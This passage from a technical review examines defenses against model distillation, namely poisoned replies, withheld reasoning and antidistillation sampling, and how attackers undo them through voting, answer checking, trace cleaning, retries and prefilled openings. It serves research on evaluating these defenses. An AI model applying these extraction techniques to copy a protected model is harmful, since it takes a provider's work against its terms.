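Diao and colleagues report all three scores, so we can calculate the share for LADS and compare it with Jiang's ratio. Their teacher was Qwen3.5-397B, and they simulated an attacker who sends ten wordings of each prompt.

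| Benchmark and student | $U$ (%) | $B$ (%) | $L$ with LADS (%) | Jiang's ratio, $L/B$ | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 0.85 | 64% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 0.82 | 74% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 0.80 | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 0.84 | 81% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 0.91 | 56% |

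The two measures can rank results in opposite orders. By Jiang's ratio, LADS did worst on HumanEval, where the student kept 91% of the undefended score. But that student was already good at coding, and LADS blocked 44% of its potential gain, the largest share in the table.

The share is meaningless for Jiang's math student because there was no gain for the attacker to keep. After light paraphrasing it comes to $(66.0 - 68.4)/(67.8 - 68.4) = 4$, or 400%. A test can also lack a gain because the student is too weak to learn. Hartman and colleagues found that neither TARS nor ADS lowered the MATH score of Llama-3.2-1B much, and suggest that the undefended student's score was already too low.

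An attacker can discard harmful data, so the strongest attacker's score cannot fall below $U$, though the attacker again needs held-back problems to notice the harm. An attacker may also do better by trying to clean the data before discarding it. Libon and colleagues found that deleting repetition from ADS traces brought students trained on them back above their starting score at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

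### Which differences exceed noise?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so a score on it carries sampling error. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Jiang's undefended student scored $p = 0.678$ on the $n = 500$ problems in MATH-500, so the standard error of its score is 2.1 percentage points. If we treat two students' results as independent samples with similar scores, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 3 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points. On HumanEval+, where $p = 0.915$ and $n = 164$, the margin is also about 6 points, or ten problems.

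On MATH-500, only removing the reasoning produced a difference larger than this margin, at 36.4 points, or six times as large. The next largest difference was 4.4 points, for medium-strength paraphrasing. No difference on HumanEval+ comes close to ten problems.

Treating the samples as independent is cautious, because all the students answered the same questions. A paired test would instead depend on how many questions one student got right and the other got wrong. Medium-strength paraphrasing lowered the student's score by 22 questions out of 500. That drop would be statistically significant if the students trained with and without paraphrasing differed on fewer than about 126 questions, but Jiang reports only total scores. With nine defenses to compare, one significant result could also easily arise by chance.

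For MT-Bench, the margin depends on how much the grades vary between questions, which Jiang does not report. If their standard deviation were 1.5 points, the margin for a difference between two students on 80 questions would be about 0.46 points. Only the fall of 0.57 points with 30% false solutions would clearly exceed it. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the margin would be 0.62 points, and none of the differences would exceed it.

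A defense may have had an effect even if the difference is within the margin. Light paraphrasing lowered the math score by 1.8 points, which is consistent with a true effect anywhere between a loss of about 8 points and a gain of about 4. Jiang's results therefore rule out a collapse in math scores under paraphrasing, poisoning or truncation, but not a moderate loss.

These margins leave out noise from training, since a second student trained on the same data would score somewhat differently. Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds. The standard errors of their adaptive students' average GSM8K scores imply that individual runs varied by about 0.3 points on undefended data and about 2.5 points on ADS data, so defended data may make training less predictable. Jiang's results come from a single seed, so their true margins are wider than 6 points by an unknown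 amount.

### One pair of models

More questions and seeds would make Jiang's results more precise, but only for the same pair of Qwen models. The LADS results show how much the student can matter. With the same teacher and prompts, Llama-3.1-8B kept 61% of the available gain on MATH, while DeepSeek-Math-7B kept 81%.

Some defenses also depend on a helper model. ADS uses a small proxy student to estimate which words will harm an attacker's student. When Allouah and colleagues replaced a 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter one from the same family and left the strength setting unchanged, the teacher's GSM8K accuracy dropped from 82% to 21%. They had to retune the defense before comparing attackers again.

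## Do voting and answer checking undo poisoned or withheld answers?

Jiang suggests that a stronger attacker could try consensus voting and answer verification, but *DistillGuard* tests neither. Both seem well suited to countering poisoning, because an attacker might outvote or discard the wrong answers in poisoned replies. How well they work depends on how the provider chooses which replies to poison, and on whether the attacker is short of calls or short of prompts.

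### How the two methods work

In consensus voting, the attacker sends the teacher the same question several times, finds the most common final answer, and trains on one of the replies that reached it. Suppose the teacher is asked five times about the plane's empty seats, where the correct answer is 24, and answers 24, 72, 24, 24 and 72. The attacker keeps one of the three replies that reached 24. The attacker doesn't need to know the right answer beforehand, but pays for five calls to get one training example.

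An attacker can start verifying answers with a single call, by comparing the final answer with a known one or running a program against test cases. If the reply fails, the attacker drops it and either asks again or moves on to another question. Developers who distill openly do much the same. *HEAL* (2026) describes building a training set by sampling a teacher's replies and keeping those that pass a quality check. An attacker who follows this practice would remove many poisoned replies without suspecting that the provider had poisoned anything.

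### A worked example

Suppose the provider poisons each reply independently with probability 0.3. Assume that unpoisoned replies are always right and that all poisoned replies to a question give the same wrong answer. The attacker can make 10,000 calls and has plenty of prompts.

The naive attacker sends 10,000 different prompts and gets 7,000 right examples and 3,000 wrong ones. An attacker who asks every question five times can cover only 2,000 prompts. A vote comes out right if at least three of the five replies are unpoisoned, which has probability

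$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.7^{j}\,0.3^{5-j} \approx 0.837$$

Voting therefore yields about 1,674 right examples and 326 wrong ones. This raises the share of right examples from 70% to 84%, but leaves the attacker with only about a quarter as many right examples as the naive attacker collected. Verification does better on both counts, since it keeps the naive attacker's 7,000 right examples and drops all 3,000 wrong ones.

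Voting looks better when prompts are scarce. Suppose the attacker still has 10,000 calls but only 2,000 prompts. The naive attacker now gets 1,400 right examples and 600 wrong ones, and leaves 8,000 calls unused. Voting gives 1,674 right and 326 wrong, as before, but that is now more right examples and fewer wrong ones than the naive attacker gets. An attacker who checks each reply and asks again after a failure, with at most five calls per prompt, gets right replies to all but about five of the 2,000 prompts and uses about 2,850 calls.

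Whether voting helps therefore depends on which the attacker runs out of first, calls or prompts, so it is a good idea to count the two separately, as Libon and colleagues do.

### Poisoning per call and per prompt

The example assumes that the provider makes a new random choice on every call. A provider could instead decide once per prompt and return the same false solution every time. All five votes then agree, so voting changes nothing. Verification still removes the wrong replies, but repeating those prompts no longer produces correct ones. The table compares the cases, with right examples first and wrong ones second.

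| Attacker | Poisoned per call, unlimited prompts | Poisoned per call, 2,000 prompts | Poisoned per prompt, 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 7,000 / 3,000 | 1,400 / 600 | 1,400 / 600 |
| Five-way voting | 1,674 / 326 | 1,674 / 326 | 1,400 / 600 |
| Verification with retries | 7,000 / 0 | 1,995 / 0 | 1,400 / 0 |

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang poisoned per prompt and ran the teacher at temperature 0, which removes the randomness from its choice of words. An attacker who repeated a question would therefore have received the same text each time. Jiang lists voting among the strategies that can only improve on the naive result, but against this poisoning it could at best have matched that result, using several times as many queries.

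Fixed poisoning makes errors harder for honest customers to catch, because a customer who doubts an answer and asks again to check it gets the same error.

An attacker might also reword the question. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) and *QUEEN* (2024) describe earlier attacks on image classifiers that averaged the replies to several altered copies of one image to cancel out a defense's distortions. This can work even if an identical image always gets an identical reply. With text, it depends on whether the provider treats a reworded question as a new prompt. LADS, the method of Diao and colleagues, already groups prompts by meaning to choose a random seed, and a provider could use similar groups to choose which questions to poison. The LADS results don't show how well this would work, because LADS inserts no wrong answers and leaves repeated replies within one account independent. There seems to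 be no published test of fixed false replies against a language-model attacker who votes.

### When the wrong answer wins the vote

Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. If the provider poisons 60% of replies and the poisoned replies all give the same wrong answer, 40% of single replies are right, but only 32% of majority votes over five replies are. A provider could hardly do this to all customers, since most of their replies would be false, but it could do it to accounts it has flagged or on a small set of questions.

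The same threshold appears in research on model extraction, an older term for copying a model through its query interface. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, analyzed a provider who randomly gives wrong answers from a two-class classifier. Suppose an attacker needs $q$ queries to copy the undefended classifier, and let $\rho$ be the highest probability of a wrong reply on any input. If $\rho$ is below one half, the attacker can copy the defended classifier by repeating every query and taking a vote, with a total of

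$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\; q\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries, where $\delta$ is a small probability of failure that the attacker accepts. The logarithm grows slowly, so a larger task adds little to the number of repeats per input. The fraction, however, grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches one half. For $\rho = 0.3$, $q = 2{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 530 calls per question. That is far more than five because the attacker wants every vote to be right, whereas five-way voting in the worked example leaves 16% of them wrong.

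Chandrasekaran and colleagues call plain voting expensive and used a cheaper algorithm in their experiments. With 40% of the answers flipped, it copied a classifier with 64 input features in 36,546 queries, which would have cost $3.65 at Amazon's prices. Without the noise, another algorithm needed 900 queries, which would have cost $0.09.

The proof requires the error rate to stay below one half on every input. A provider can break this condition by concentrating the errors on a few inputs while answering most of them correctly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested one such defense, which draws a slightly different classifier for each query, so that the answers vary most where the classes meet. The defense defeated the best algorithms of the time for choosing queries. But, as with the attack on TARS, a simpler strategy did better, and an attacker could still copy the model by just training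 on a set of labeled points, without adapting the queries to earlier answers.

Voting can still recover the right answer when more than half of the replies are poisoned, if the wrong answers differ from each other. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that with many classes, a classifier's right class can be the most common reply if the errors are spread evenly over enough of the others. A math problem has many possible wrong answers, so to defeat voting, a provider has to make the false solutions agree. Jiang's method asks the teacher to solve the problem but arrive at a wrong answer, without specifying which one.

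*CREDIT* (2026) tested an attacker who sends the same input to a classifier repeatedly and averages the noisy outputs. The accuracy of the copied model collapsed as the number of repeats rose, which seems to contradict the finding that repetition works. But *CREDIT* held the total number of queries fixed, so every repeat replaced a new input, while Chandrasekaran and colleagues let the total grow. *CREDIT* concludes that such attacks are inherently inefficient, but this follows only for an attacker who has more inputs than calls. An attacker with 2,000 prompts and more than 2,000 calls can repeat prompts without leaving any out.

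### Replies that no one can count or check

Voting requires a way to tell when two replies agree. This is easy for a number but hard for a short story or an explanation, where two good replies rarely share a sentence. *SMSR* (2026) describes a worse problem, the "consistent minority effect", in which poisoned replies win the vote even though they are outnumbered. If three honest replies are worded differently and two poisoned ones are nearly identical, a count of matching text gives the poisoned version two votes and each honest version one. *SMSR* studied false information planted in an AI agent's memory, not distillation, but an attacker who compares the wording of open-ended replies would face the same problem.

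Verification works only on prompts with a known answer, a solver or a test. In Jiang's training set, 6,000 of the 10,000 prompts were math and code problems with checkable answers, and 4,000 were open-ended. If the 30% poisoning fell evenly on both parts, perfect checking would remove 1,800 false math and code replies but leave about 1,200 false open-ended ones. About 15% of the remaining 8,200 examples would still be poisoned. The open-ended examples may also matter most, since MT-Bench, which tests this kind of reply, was the only benchmark on which Jiang's poisoning had a visible effect.

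Checkers also make mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the problem for code, where a wrong program can pass the tests and a correct one can fail them. The first error lets some poisoned answers through, and the second discards good data.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A check on the final answer does not examine the steps before it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) measured how often correct answers follow invalid reasoning, using synthetic grade-school problems in which a program can check every step. The reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% with 23. The model had seen only valid reasoning in training, so nobody had planted these errors. A provider could deliberately produce such traces by corrupting the steps and keeping the answer. Replies with correct answers would still pass the check, and customers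 who wanted only the answer would lose nothing.

How much this would harm a student is uncertain. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), researchers read a teacher's replies that had correct answers to questions about dates and picked out those with sound reasoning. A student trained on only those did 5% to 11% worse than one trained on all the replies with correct answers, apparently because the selection left too few examples.

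*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), however, trained a model on its own solutions to logic problems whose answers it could often guess. Training on every solution that reached the right answer did not meaningfully improve the model, but training only on solutions whose logic a separate tool had certified did. A correct answer is therefore stronger evidence of sound reasoning on a problem like the airplane question, where 24 is hard to reach by luck, than on a true-or-false question.

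### Does cleaner data make a better student?

The worked example counts right and wrong examples, but the attacker cares about the student's score. There seems to be no published experiment in which an attacker votes on or verifies a language model's deliberately poisoned replies and then trains a student on what remains. The closest is an experiment by Hartman and colleagues, in which the attacker asked each question four times and chose a reply by its length. This helped the attacker against ADS and hurt against TARS. However, neither defense is designed to insert wrong answers, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of voting or of checking answers.

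Experiments with unintentional mistakes suggest that removing wrong answers may help the attacker little. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), a model trained only on reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers averaged 63.1% across several benchmarks, 3.2 points less than a model trained only on traces with right answers. Corrupting 70% of the digits in the traces lowered the score by 4.3 points. Deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps did much more damage, and checking the final answer would not reveal any of these changes.

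Checking answers can even do harm when data are scarce. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 traces with training on only the 421 that had correct answers. The smaller set gave a score of 43.3% instead of 50.0% on one math contest, and 33.3% instead of 53.3% on another. Each contest had 30 problems, so the differences are two and six problems, and the first could easily be chance. The paper attributes the lower scores to the filter mostly removing long attempts at hard problems, which contained useful reasoning despite their wrong answers. Filtering also reduced the amount of data, so the comparison can't show whether 421 correct traces are better than 421 unselected ones.

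The amount of data also mattered in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which trained models to judge answers to questions about images. Choosing the training data by majority vote gave results 8.6% and 9.5% better on two benchmarks than choosing it by the known correct answers. Voting kept more examples, and its results fell when the researchers cut its data to the size of the set chosen by correct answers.

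These findings may not carry over to poisoning. A model's accidental error on a hard problem may follow mostly sound reasoning, while a deliberately false solution may contain a bad step on an easy problem. The same error may also recur across thousands of examples, so that the student learns it as a rule. On the other hand, Jiang's math scores barely changed under poisoning, which fits the view that students tolerate many wrong answers, although that student had nothing to gain from the replies in the first place. To settle this, a researcher would have to train students on poisoned data before and after verification, and on a random subset the same size as the verified one.

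### Reasoning the student writes for itself

Voting and answer checking don't recover withheld reasoning, since a bare answer such as "24" can pass both without giving the attacker any reasoning to train on. Jiang suggests that the attacker instead have the student write its own reasoning and use the correct answers to decide which attempts to keep.

The method predates distillation defenses. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a handful of questions with worked reasoning. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each question in a large training set, and the researchers kept the attempts that reached the known answer. Where the model failed, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led there. They then trained the original model on all the successful attempts and used the improved model to start the next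 round.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday situations, the model scored 72.5% after this process and 60.0% after training on answers alone. On the math problems in GSM8K, the scores were 10.7% and 5.8%. The smaller gain in math is unsurprising, because GPT-J solved so few problems that only 28.7% of the training questions supplied an example. Zelikman and colleagues found GPT-2 too weak to start the process even on simple arithmetic. When they made the sampling more random to collect more successes, they got more right answers with bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

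An attacker's chance of success therefore depends on the student's ability before training. Allouah and colleagues' Llama student initially scored 0.76% on GSM8K, so at that rate it would solve about 40 of their 5,238 training problems in the first round. Jiang's student could already solve 68.4% of MATH-500, so it would produce plenty of correct reasoning to train on. Training on its own full solutions should also avoid the drop to 31.4% that followed training on bare answers, because the student would not be learning to skip steps, but it is unknown whether it would end up above 68.4%.

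Researchers still use and extend the method. *EpiCaR* (2026) includes STaR as a baseline and notes that it often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) builds reasoning from verified answers and a model's own attempts, without reference solutions. According to *TraceForge* (2026), earlier work found that synthesized reasoning can teach more than bare answers, and sometimes more than the teacher's original reasoning, though with weaker results on code. However, *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model that can see the solution tends to refer to it in its reasoning and corrects itself less often.

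None of this work measures what an attacker gains from a teacher whose reasoning is withheld. A fair test would compare a student that trains itself on the teacher's answers with a baseline student that trains itself without them. The baseline is needed because GSM8K and MATH come with answers. An attacker who uses those answers to select the student's reasoning doesn't need the teacher, so any resulting improvement is not leakage.

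The teacher's answers are worth paying for only on questions whose answers the attacker doesn't know, so the attacker can't check them. Zelikman and colleagues suggest replacing known answers with a majority vote over many attempts. If the votes come from the teacher, this fails when poisoning makes the teacher repeat the same false answer to a given prompt. The false answer wins the vote, and the student keeps whatever reasoning leads to it.

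Wrong answers may do more damage in this kind of training than in plain imitation, because the recorded answer decides which reasoning the training reinforces. When a student imitates a long trace, the final answer is only a few tokens out of hundreds. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a related method that rewards a model when its own attempt reaches the recorded answer. Models trained on truly incorrect answers did 8% to 10% worse on math than models trained on clean ones. Earlier studies had reported almost no loss, but Zhu and Kang found that the supposedly all-wrong answers in those studies included many right ones. A provider who both withholds reasoning and poisons some answers might therefore get more protection than from either measure alone, but the poisoned answers would harm every customer who relies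 on them. That combination, too, appears to be untested.

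## Does antidistillation sampling survive cleaning, retries and a changed interface?

An attacker can counter poisoned solutions by dropping replies with wrong answers. This filter is less effective against antidistillation sampling (ADS), because a reasoning trace can reach the right answer and still harm a student model trained on it. But harmful traces can often be recognized from their text. On grade-school math, an attacker who deletes obvious junk, asks more often or chooses how replies begin can recover most of the student performance lost to ADS.

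### How ADS picks each word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, the teacher gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability $p_T(v)$, based on the text so far, and draws the next token at random. The temperature, $\tau$, controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens.

ADS also accounts for how each token would affect a student trained on it. The provider doesn't know which student the attacker will use, so Savani and colleagues use a proxy student with weights $\theta$, which gives each token $v$ a probability $p_\theta(v)$. Their proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and they tested the defense on a student from another family, Llama-3.2-3B. To measure how badly the proxy does at the task, they set aside 30% of the training prompts, had the teacher answer them, and computed the proxy's loss $\ell$, which is high when the proxy gives the tokens of those answers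 low probability.

Now suppose the proxy takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, on a candidate token $v$. The step changes its weights to

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v)$$

and the harm done by the token is the change in loss:

$$\Delta(v) = \ell(\theta') - \ell(\theta)$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, training on the token made the proxy worse at the task.

Computing this directly would take a training step and a full evaluation for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in every reply. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For small steps, $\Delta$ is proportional to an inner product,

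$$\left\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v) \right\rangle$$

which measures how well two directions of change in the proxy's weights line up. One direction makes the proxy worse at the task, and the other makes the token more likely. An inner product is the same in either order. So instead of measuring how much training on a token raises the loss, the provider can measure how much a change that raises the loss also raises the token's probability. This is far cheaper, because a single pass through a model gives the probabilities of all tokens at once.

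The provider computes $g = \nabla \ell(\theta)$ once, before serving any customers, and stores two copies of the proxy. One copy has moved slightly along $g$ and is worse at the task, and the other has moved slightly against $g$ and is better. The estimated harm of each token is the difference between the two copies' log probabilities, divided by the distance between them:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(v) = \frac{\log p_{\theta + \epsilon g}(v) - \log p_{\theta - \epsilon g}(v)}{2\epsilon}$$

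A token scores high if the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the better copy does. The teacher then draws its next token with probabilities proportional to

$$p_T(v)^{1/\tau}\; e^{\lambda \widehat{\Delta}(v)}$$

where the strength $\lambda$ sets how much the harm to a student counts. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher samples as usual.

ADS mostly changes the text at points where no continuation has a probability close to 1. Suppose the teacher is calculating how many seats the plane has, and gives "96" a probability of 0.9 and an irrelevant word 0.1. At the temperature of 0.6 that Savani and colleagues used, ordinary sampling picks "96" 97.5% of the time. If the term $\lambda\widehat{\Delta}$ is larger by 3 for the irrelevant word than for "96", ADS picks "96" 66% of the time. But if the teacher had given "96" a probability of 0.9999, ADS would still almost always pick it, given the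 same difference in the term.

Each token requires two passes through the proxy on top of the usual pass through the teacher. With a proxy about half the teacher's size, this roughly doubles the computation for every reply.

### The original results

On GSM8K, Savani and colleagues found that ADS lowered the student's score from 65% to 56%, while the teacher's fell only from 90% to 89%. Raising the temperature enough to cause the same drop in the teacher's score did not lower the student's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the undefended teacher scored 72% and its student up to 52%. With ADS set to reduce the teacher's accuracy by 4%, the student's score fell as low as 40%. The results were broadly similar when the teacher, proxy and student all came from the Qwen family or all from the Llama family.

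During training, the student's loss fell as usual on the ADS traces but rose on the held-out traces. The student was learning from the ADS traces, and this made it worse at ordinary reasoning.

To test whether calculating the harm matters, Savani and colleagues also shuffled the $\widehat{\Delta}$ values among the tokens and flipped their signs at random. This keeps the size of the disturbance but removes the information about which tokens do harm. They take the comparison as evidence that the information is useful, but they also call the shuffled version a strong baseline. Some of the damage probably comes from disrupting the text in any way, and an attacker can often see and repair such disruption.

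The untrained student does very poorly on its own, so Savani and colleagues measured the undistilled baseline with worked examples in its prompt to show it how to answer. This makes the baseline higher than it might seem. ADS pushed the distilled student below it with the teacher still at 70%, but that student may still be far better than the original model without the examples.

### Budgets and interface

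All these results come from naive attackers. Libon and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with more capable ones. Alongside the query budget $Q$ and the data budget $D$, their threat model has an interface profile $P$, which covers

- what a customer can send besides a prompt, such as sampling settings, earlier turns of a conversation, tools or the opening words of the reply;
- what the provider does to a reply before delivering it, such as summarizing it, cutting it short or removing parts;
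- what the customer gets back, which may include token probabilities as well as text.

Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defense should always state all three, because the same defense can look strong under one combination and weak under another. Their experiments vary the number of calls and one item in the profile, but keep the original teacher (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B), student and 5,231 prompts.

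They focus on defense strengths that keep the teacher at least 70% accurate, a loss of at most 20 points, reasoning that a provider would not accept a larger loss. In their setup, this means $\lambda \leq 0.107$. At the strongest settings in this range, the naive attacker's student loses about 40 points, twice as many as the teacher.

### Cleaning the traces

Cleaning needs no extra calls or special access, so even the attacker in the original experiment could have done it. Libon and colleagues tried six methods, each on one reply per prompt.

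| Cleaning method | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| Delete repeated characters, lines and phrases | Rises above the undistilled baseline at every tested strength that leaves the teacher at least 70% accurate |
| Delete repetition, then delete junk tokens picked out by GPT-4o mini | Loses only about as many points as the teacher |
| Have the student model rewrite each trace | Similar at mild strengths, then level at around 40% |
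| Delete repetition, then delete improbable words | Worse than deleting repetition alone |
| Delete repetition, then insert phrases such as "hmm" | Little better than deleting repetition alone |
| Drop traces with wrong answers | Slightly better than no cleaning |

Deleting repetition works because ADS traces often go wrong by repeating junk words. The junk tends to appear at the start of a trace and between paragraphs. Once a junk word has appeared a few times, the teacher becomes more likely to produce it again, and often repeats it until the reply reaches its length limit. In one trace that Libon and colleagues print, the teacher correctly calculates that a man spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then repeats a two-letter emoticon for dozens of lines. Removing the repetition leaves a sound solution with a stray word in it.

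Another printed trace shows why deleting improbable words backfires. The teacher correctly calculates that a tennis player missed 110 balls, then digresses into the weather in Wisconsin and ends in a long loop. The filter removed ordinary words from the openings of several steps but left much of the digression. Language models also assign high probability to loops. Hartman and colleagues found that perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately, was about 15% lower for ADS traces on GSM8K than for undefended ones.

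Filtering out traces with wrong answers does little because most of the harmful traces have right answers. If the teacher is 70% accurate, the filter removes at most about 30% of the traces and leaves the harmful text in the rest.

Even after the best cleaning, ADS works better than raising the temperature, which barely lowers the student's score over the same range. But ADS no longer hurts the attacker more than it hurts customers. A defense that takes two points from the attacker for every point it takes from customers may be worth having, but a one-for-one trade is much harder to justify because the customers have done nothing wrong.

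### Asking again

ADS makes fresh random choices each time, so an attacker who gets a garbled reply may get a clean one by asking again. Savani and colleagues present this variability as a strength, because if a defense always distorts the same input in the same way, an attacker can collect pairs of inputs and outputs and learn to undo the distortion.

In Libon and colleagues' tests, retrying up to one, two or three times after a wrong answer made little difference when the budget was fixed at 5,231 calls and repetition was deleted.

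A likely reason is that retries within a fixed budget remove wrong traces without adding right ones, and removing wrong traces barely helps against ADS. Suppose every call has a 70% chance of a right answer. Asking each prompt once gives about 3,662 right traces and 1,569 wrong ones. If the attacker retries each failure once, a prompt takes 1.3 calls on average, so the same budget covers only about 4,024 prompts. Of these, 91% end with a right answer, which is again about 3,662. In practice the retries go to harder questions, so they may even produce slightly fewer right traces.

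Extra calls let the attacker retry a failed prompt instead of giving it up. Libon and colleagues tested up to four times as many calls as prompts, allowing at most two retries after a failure and deleting repetition. At the three weakest settings of ADS, making twice as many calls as prompts (10,462) brought the student's score almost back to what it would be with an equally accurate teacher that didn't use ADS. At the strongest setting they tested, which is far outside the useful range, extra calls made almost no difference because retries rarely produced a clean trace.

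They conclude that changing one number in the threat model can turn a 40% loss for the student into a loss of a few percent. This somewhat overstates the effect of the budget. The 40% loss appears to come from a naive attacker who doesn't clean the traces, while the attacker with extra calls also deletes repetition, so part of the improvement comes from cleaning.

The attacker also uses GSM8K's answer key to choose which questions to retry, so this choice would be harder for problems without known answers.

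### How many calls should a test allow?

If the result depends so heavily on the query budget, a researcher needs a principled way to choose it. Libon and colleagues propose the matched-utility budget. ADS makes the teacher less reliable for everyone, so an honest customer who needs a right answer will sometimes have to ask more than once. The attacker uses the same service and has no reason to accept a tighter limit. The test should therefore allow

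$$Q = D \times \mathbb{E}[N_\lambda]$$

where $N_\lambda$ is the number of calls an honest customer needs to get a right answer to a prompt at strength $\lambda$. If each call had an independent 70% chance of success, the average would be $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ calls, and the attacker could make about 7,473.

This budget grows with the strength of the defense. A provider who turns up $\lambda$ to do more harm to students also makes customers retry more, which justifies giving the attacker more retries. With the matched-utility budget, the student recovers almost completely at the stronger settings within the useful range. Libon and colleagues estimated this recovery by interpolating between the budgets they tested rather than measuring it separately.

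The average number of calls per prompt is hard to estimate because a few difficult prompts can dominate it. Libon and colleagues tried each prompt up to 16 times and averaged only over the prompts that the teacher solved, which were more than 90% of them in the useful range. They note that this underestimates the true average, possibly by a lot. If 90% of the prompts take 1.5 calls on average and the rest are still unsolved after 16, including the unsolved prompts at 16 calls each raises the average from 1.5 to almost 3. At $\lambda = 0.182$, the teacher solved only 67% of the prompts in 16 tries, and they do not report a matched-utility result.

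Many real customers would give up long before the sixteenth try. More importantly, a customer usually can't tell that an answer is wrong without already knowing the right one. The budget makes the most sense for tasks such as programming, where checking a solution is easier than finding it. On other tasks, honest customers may retry only when a reply is visibly garbled, which would justify fewer calls.

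A provider could also make retries useless by returning the same distorted output each time. *ADS-C* (2026), which adapts ADS to classifiers, does this by making its random choices once for each input. The errors then don't average out, so a student learns them. A text version could stop an attacker from getting a cleaner trace by asking again, but the attacker could still delete repetition from the trace. The distortion would also be fixed, and Savani and colleagues consider fixed distortions easier to undo.

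### Choosing how the reply begins

Some providers let a customer write the opening of a reply, called a prefill, which the model then continues. Libon and colleagues had the attacker prefill every reply with the same ordinary word. This raised the student's score by about 5 points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, the student almost fully recovered whenever the teacher stayed at least 70% accurate.

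A single opening word can matter a lot in a reply of several hundred words because the ADS sampling formula has most effect where the teacher's next-word prediction is uncertain. Libon and colleagues confirmed that ADS changes the teacher's top choice more often at such points. Many openings are plausible at the start of a reply, and ADS often inserts junk there. A sensible first word makes the teacher's later predictions more certain, so ADS changes fewer of the later words too. At the weakest setting, the traces are already mostly clean, and fixing the opening adds few right answers.

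A provider who tested ADS without prefill and then deployed it behind an interface that allows prefill, as DeepSeek's API does, would have much less protection than the test suggested. The same could happen if the provider added prefill later, so Libon and colleagues recommend repeating the tests whenever the interface changes.

### Is the attacker's own computation free?

Libon and colleagues do not count the attacker's own computation against the attack. Their main results use only cleaning that deletes repetition, which takes very little computation, so these results do not depend on ignoring a large amount of it.

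The more elaborate methods fit the assumption less well. The best one sends every trace to GPT-4o mini, which runs on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI charges for each call. The cost would be small here, because even at 1,024 tokens each, the limit in the original ADS experiments, 5,231 traces would total about 5 million tokens. Longer traces or more of them would cost more.

A helper model also makes it harder to tell where the student's improvement comes from. If GPT-4o mini rewrote the traces, the student might be learning from GPT-4o mini instead of the teacher. Libon and colleagues avoided this by letting GPT-4o mini only delete tokens and by hiding the final answer from it. For the rewriting method, they used the student model itself, which the attacker already had.

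If the assumption were literally true, an attacker with unlimited free computation could train a comparable model from scratch and would not need the teacher. Libon and colleagues come close to this point when they recommend setting budgets by what an attacker could afford compared with the next-best alternative. By that standard, local work should count as free only if it costs little compared with the calls it saves or the model it produces. Cleaning and giving some traces more weight during training easily meet that standard. Reinforcement learning, which *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies to students after training them on ADS traces, can cost far more.

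To find out which cleaning method works, the attacker also has to train a student on each version of the data. This takes little computation for a student with 3 billion parameters, but an attacker training a very large model could run only a few such trials.

### One defense on one set of problems

Libon and colleagues set out to show that whether a defense is judged effective can depend on the threat model. One example is enough to show that, but not to show how other defenses would perform. ADS leaves obvious artifacts in the traces, while a defense that deletes sentences or rewrites traces fluently may leave nothing to clean. Libon and colleagues also did not test an attacker with fewer calls than prompts, an interface that returns token probabilities, or a provider who summarizes the traces after applying ADS.

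Even for ADS, the results may depend on how long the solutions are. GSM8K solutions are short, so a teacher often finishes the reasoning before a loop begins, and the attacker can cut the loop without losing any of the reasoning. In a long solution, junk could appear in the middle and cause errors in the steps that follow.

Hartman and colleagues tested ADS on several sets of problems and report that an average ADS trace contained about 600 repeated tokens and that about 59% of it had no meaningful content. These figures probably overstate how much junk a practical version of ADS would leave, because the tests used severe settings. On GSM8K, even the mildest setting reduced the teacher's accuracy from 88.9% to 38.6%. On MATH, the same setting reduced it only from 54.7% to 53.8%, and a language model grading the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness gave them an average of 4.44 out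 of 5, compared with 4.62 for undefended traces. Cleaning may have less to repair when the visible damage is this small.

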